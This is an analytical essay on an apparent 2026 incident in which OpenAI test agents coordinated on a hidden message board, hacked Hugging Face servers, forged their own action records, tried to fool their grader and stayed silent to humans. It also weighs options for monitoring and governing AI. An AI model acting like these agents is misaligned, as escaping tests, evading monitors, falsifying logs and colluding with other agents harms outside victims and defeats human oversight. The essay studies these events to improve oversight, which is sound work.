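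On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server. Investigators found the next day that agents had taken control of it, and OpenAI took it offline, replaced it and closed the security hole the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages and another way out. OpenAI admits that the people in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

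The sensors had worked reasonably well. The failures were in pooling and judging the information, much as they were at FBI headquarters before the attacks of September 2001. A single owner had a legal right to all the data but didn't connect a report from May, an alert from June and a broken server in July. The pattern looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time, since a company that runs enormous numbers of tests must see a lot of odd behaviour. But pausing a test delays research by only a few days, so it makes sense to do it on fairly weak evidence. However, the person who decides whether to pause works for a company that wants the results.

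This should have been an easy case, because the agents made little effort to hide from people. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. An AI system trying to deceive its developer would presumably leave fewer signs. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, had run exercises in 2025 on a loss of control at an AI laboratory. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that monitoring already lagged well behind what the models could do.

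### What only the developer can see

Defenders of central monitoring can fairly reply that Hugging Face detected an intrusion but could not see the reason for it, which was in OpenAI's records.

OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days on the company's premises with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that around 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

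OpenAI first said that the models had stolen the answers to their test, but the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted information about the program that would grade them. The agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers. They expected the grader to read their records and fail any agent that had cheated, so they wanted to learn how to fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' work. An AI system did this sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it closely. Still, nobody could have corrected OpenAI's account from the damage at Hugging Face alone.

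A monitor with access to such records might also have stopped the attack. OpenAI later took a reviewing program that it already offers to customers, ran it on some of the agents' records, and found that the program would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. In another trial, agents given the instructions and surrounding software of a commercial product were more than a hundred times less likely to attack computers outside their task. These are the company's own preliminary results, obtained after it knew what to look for, but they suggest that much of the necessary monitoring already existed and was not switched on for the test.

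However, the July agents also learned to falsify the records. They found a way to make a record show a different command from the one they had run, and at least 96 of the 1,300 records contain such fakes. All the fakes investigators found were small, obvious trials aimed at the automatic grader. The agents also tried to delete earlier entries, apparently without success. If a more capable system could rewrite its own records, a central monitor would unknowingly rely on false information. A victim's records, kept on a different company's computers, would then be a valuable check.

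### One body for the world

The argument for a central authority above the companies is that if every developer monitors only itself, a careless one can endanger everybody. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect systems and require audits. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), goes further and proposes that a single international project should be the only place in the world where advanced AI is developed.

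An inspectorate would leave the developers separate and add an observer who doesn't work for any of them. A single project would have fewer machines to watch, and with no rival to race, it would have one less motive for ignoring an alarm. But the developer and the monitor would be the same organisation, as they were at OpenAI in June, and no competitor would have comparable systems that could help it notice what the project had missed.

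In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) look at how earlier international bodies have fared. They define centralisation as the degree to which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. They focus mostly on who makes the rules, but several of their points also apply to a monitor.

The first advantage of centralisation is power. The World Trade Organization is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and the conflict with climate policy took decades to resolve. Taking part in a central body also costs less. Poor countries can't send delegates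 to a dozen forums, which would also compete for the same few experts in machine learning.

However, large institutions are slow to set up. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to get 125 parties to agree to a 38 per cent cut. The July agents took under 13 hours to go from running their first command on one Hugging Face machine to having high-level access across several groups of machines. An existing inspectorate could react faster than a treaty conference, but a conference would still have to agree on what the inspectors could examine, and the technology might change during the talks.

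Central institutions can also be brittle. Lobbyists can focus their pressure on a single body, and its failure could discredit better proposals that came later. A group of separate bodies fails completely only if all of them fail together. However, Cihon and colleagues add that powerful companies and states can send people to every forum more easily than small ones can, so having many bodies doesn't guarantee protection against capture.

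Their most awkward finding for detection is probably the trade-off between breadth and depth. Strict rules deter countries from joining, so rules that everyone accepts tend to be weak. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement, for example, weakened its obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The states that lead in developing AI are the most likely to refuse intrusive inspection of it, and an inspectorate without them would cover countries with little to inspect.

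Cihon and colleagues conclude that design matters more than the degree of centralisation, and that locking in a bad central body could be worse than having a patchwork. That was a reasonable judgement in 2020, but the events of 2026 make an inspectorate look more useful. They also show that much would depend on the quality of its access. Before 1991, nuclear inspectors in Iraq saw only what Iraq declared, and an AI inspector who sees only what a company selects would be in much the same position.

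### Watching from outside

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), published three days before OpenAI's agents took over the package server, examines how much outsiders could detect without special access. The researchers interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, cyber defence and the use of public information to track weapons programmes. They asked how to spot an AI system operating outside human control, then listed 12 observable traces and rated each for how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would reveal.

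They consider two kinds of danger. In one, an agent escapes from where it is supposed to run and gathers resources for itself. In the other, an agent that an institution has legitimately installed gradually does more than anyone meant it to. They think the second is more urgent, because agents need no new abilities to do this. Their example is from December 2025, when a coding agent at Amazon's cloud-computing business received a routine repair job and decided that the best solution was to delete the working system and rebuild it, which took the service down for 13 hours.

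Five of the 12 traces rate as highly feasible to monitor and five as highly valuable, but only two rate as both. The first is users' transcripts of AI systems behaving manipulatively or disobediently. A British research centre already collects these and has documented hundreds of incidents. The second is output that does far more than the task required, or that is highly sophisticated but serves a trivial goal.

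The trace that best fits the July attack is an AI system making unexpected outside connections or copying itself to other computers. The study rates this trace high in value but low in feasibility unless a regulator can obtain private data. User transcripts would not have helped either, since there were no users. The specialists had most confidence in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most advanced models, because an escaped agent would need to keep sending requests to one of those models to function. This monitoring would probably also have missed the July agents, whose model was running at OpenAI all along.

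Some of what they did was visible to anyone, such as the files they left on public web pages, and an analyst looking for the right thing might have found them. But Bollinger and colleagues accept that, in general, open sources alone cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The most revealing evidence is in private logs, and outsiders see even less when somebody runs a model on their own machines instead of a cloud company's.

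They recommend a federated international monitor, independent of the AI companies and of any one country, that would use public sources and obtain private data through government AI institutes. Many bodies would look for threats, a shared organisation would pool their findings, and governments would keep the power to act. The researchers think philanthropists could pay for it now. They acknowledge that nobody had tested their framework on a real incident, since no one had confirmed any. An incident that arguably qualified occurred less than a month later, and on a first look the framework would not have handled it well.

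### Letting outsiders in

If outsiders can't see enough of the data and insiders don't judge it well enough, one solution is to bring outsiders in to examine it. There are several ways to do this, but none is yet a well-developed system.

Incident databases require the least from companies. Several public ones exist, and the open-source study rates them as easy to monitor but only moderately revealing. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. A database can show that the July attack was part of a pattern, which an investigation of a single case can't. But it contains only incidents that someone noticed and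 was willing to report, and entries usually appear long after the event.

METR also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data. It had neither permission in July. OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators, none of which asked how well its safeguards had worked or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Nearly all their data do come from that week, although the agreed period began on 26 June. OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public.

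OpenAI was generous in other respects. It twice invited the investigators back, first to clear up questions about how their data had been compiled and run more experiments, and then to study a much larger set of records. METR took no fee, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that some drafting and editing decisions reflected a worry that companies might stop inviting investigators. Any scheme that depends on an invitation has this weakness. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version posted on the discussion site LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted access like that of the American agency that investigates air crashes, which does not need an airline's invitation.

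Evaluators who work permanently inside a company could investigate before an accident happens. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, proposed that AI developers accept such evaluators. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. An embedded evaluator might well have heard about the May messages and could have asked why nobody had told the people in charge of incidents. How much this helped would depend on whether the evaluator could warn anyone outside the company.

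At the end of the same month, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor who visits once a year won't catch an attack that lasts three days, but might find that alarms don't reach the right people, which was the problem at OpenAI in June.

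Employees of AI developers can see how their company's systems behave without being granted special access. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff who report a substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. An engineer who saw agents leaving each other notes about missing files would have struggled to argue that the notes showed such a danger. The law protects employees who already understand how serious a sign is, but early signs usually look trivial.

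### Should AI systems police one another?

Human observers may be too slow and too few. The three investigators of the July attack had to leave most of the reading to AI systems, because many of the records were millions of words long. Applying his general view of accountability, Brin argues in a 2023 essay for *Wired*, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, that people can't supervise systems much cleverer than themselves, but can set those systems to compete and inform on one another, just as someone attacked by a clever lawyer hires another lawyer. He would give each AI system a registered identity, tied to a particular piece of hardware, so that others could know which system they were dealing with and hold it to account.

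The July attack at first seems to be strong evidence against relying on many watchers. Each of the roughly 1,200 agents could see what the others were doing, and about 700 joined in. That total understates how readily they joined, because many of the rest had stopped running before the attack or arrived after its peak. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One concluded: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent decided that the attack was malicious and refused any involvement.

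A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, but none did. Some reasoned that this was not their task or saw no way to do it, and some reported their concerns to the message board. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had even a 1 per cent chance of raising the alarm, the chance that all would stay silent would have been about 0.09 per cent. So either each attacker's chance was much lower, or they kept silent for shared reasons, and probably both.

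The agents involved had several reasons to behave alike. About 95 per cent were copies of one experimental model, and the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of a model have the same training, so they have much the same dispositions. The agents were also working on similar tasks, had mostly run into the same obstacle, and were reading one another's messages.

A standard statistical formula shows that many observers may be little better than a few if their errors are correlated. If *n* observers each make an estimate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r* (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), then averaging all *n* estimates is as accurate as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones.

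| Correlation between two agents' errors | What 700 agents are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 700 independent observers |
| 0.01 | 88 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

Nobody has measured the correlation for the July agents, but one episode suggests that it was high. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce answers that would have earned a perfect score. They didn't use them, because a research paper had led them to expect the grader to check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI had not built that check, but over the next few days hundreds of agents tried to defeat it, and broke into another company partly for that purpose. Despite all their discussion, the agents never corrected the mistake.

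Yet the agents corrected one another fairly often on smaller matters. One claimed, on thin evidence, that it could predict when their computers would restart, and others quickly proved it wrong. Another asked whether it could use a hacked account to email a researcher, but a third vetoed the idea as improper, and the agent that had asked obeyed. This was, in a way, the kind of mutual criticism Brin describes, but it improved the agents' methods without challenging their shared aim.

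None of this quite tests Brin's proposal, because nobody had asked the agents to watch each other or given them anyone to report to, and their training had rewarded cooperation. The lawyers he describes have different clients. An AI system that worked for somebody else and was assigned to look for misconduct might behave quite differently.

The evidence on how well AI reviewers detect dangerous behaviour is mixed. OpenAI's reviewing program did well on the records it was shown. But the outside investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, including those of its own copies, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious changes to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first reviewer failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer, asked to check the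 first, suggested that it might have been too harsh because the other agents had approved the plan. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate lying, but they were not confident that they would have detected it.

Using models from different companies should help, though perhaps less than hoped, because the companies train them on much the same text by similar methods. Agents from other developers have also set up unauthorised message boards. Rewards for informing may not be a reliable incentive either. Several of the July agents deliberately ruined their own chance of passing the test to get information for the others, and an individual bounty would do little to motivate an agent willing to do that.

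The best evidence for Brin comes from the victim's defences. According to IST, Hugging Face's detection relied substantially on its own AI-based defences, so AI systems assigned to protect the victim did help to catch other AI systems. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* adds that Hugging Face had been unable to use the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic against the intruders and had turned to Chinese ones. Frustration over this led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open tools for defence. If only a few companies can decide who may use the strongest AI, they also control how well everyone else can watch them.

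The defenders were lucky that the AI systems attacking them were trying to pass a test and mostly didn't care whether people saw them. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it "might be the last one we get".
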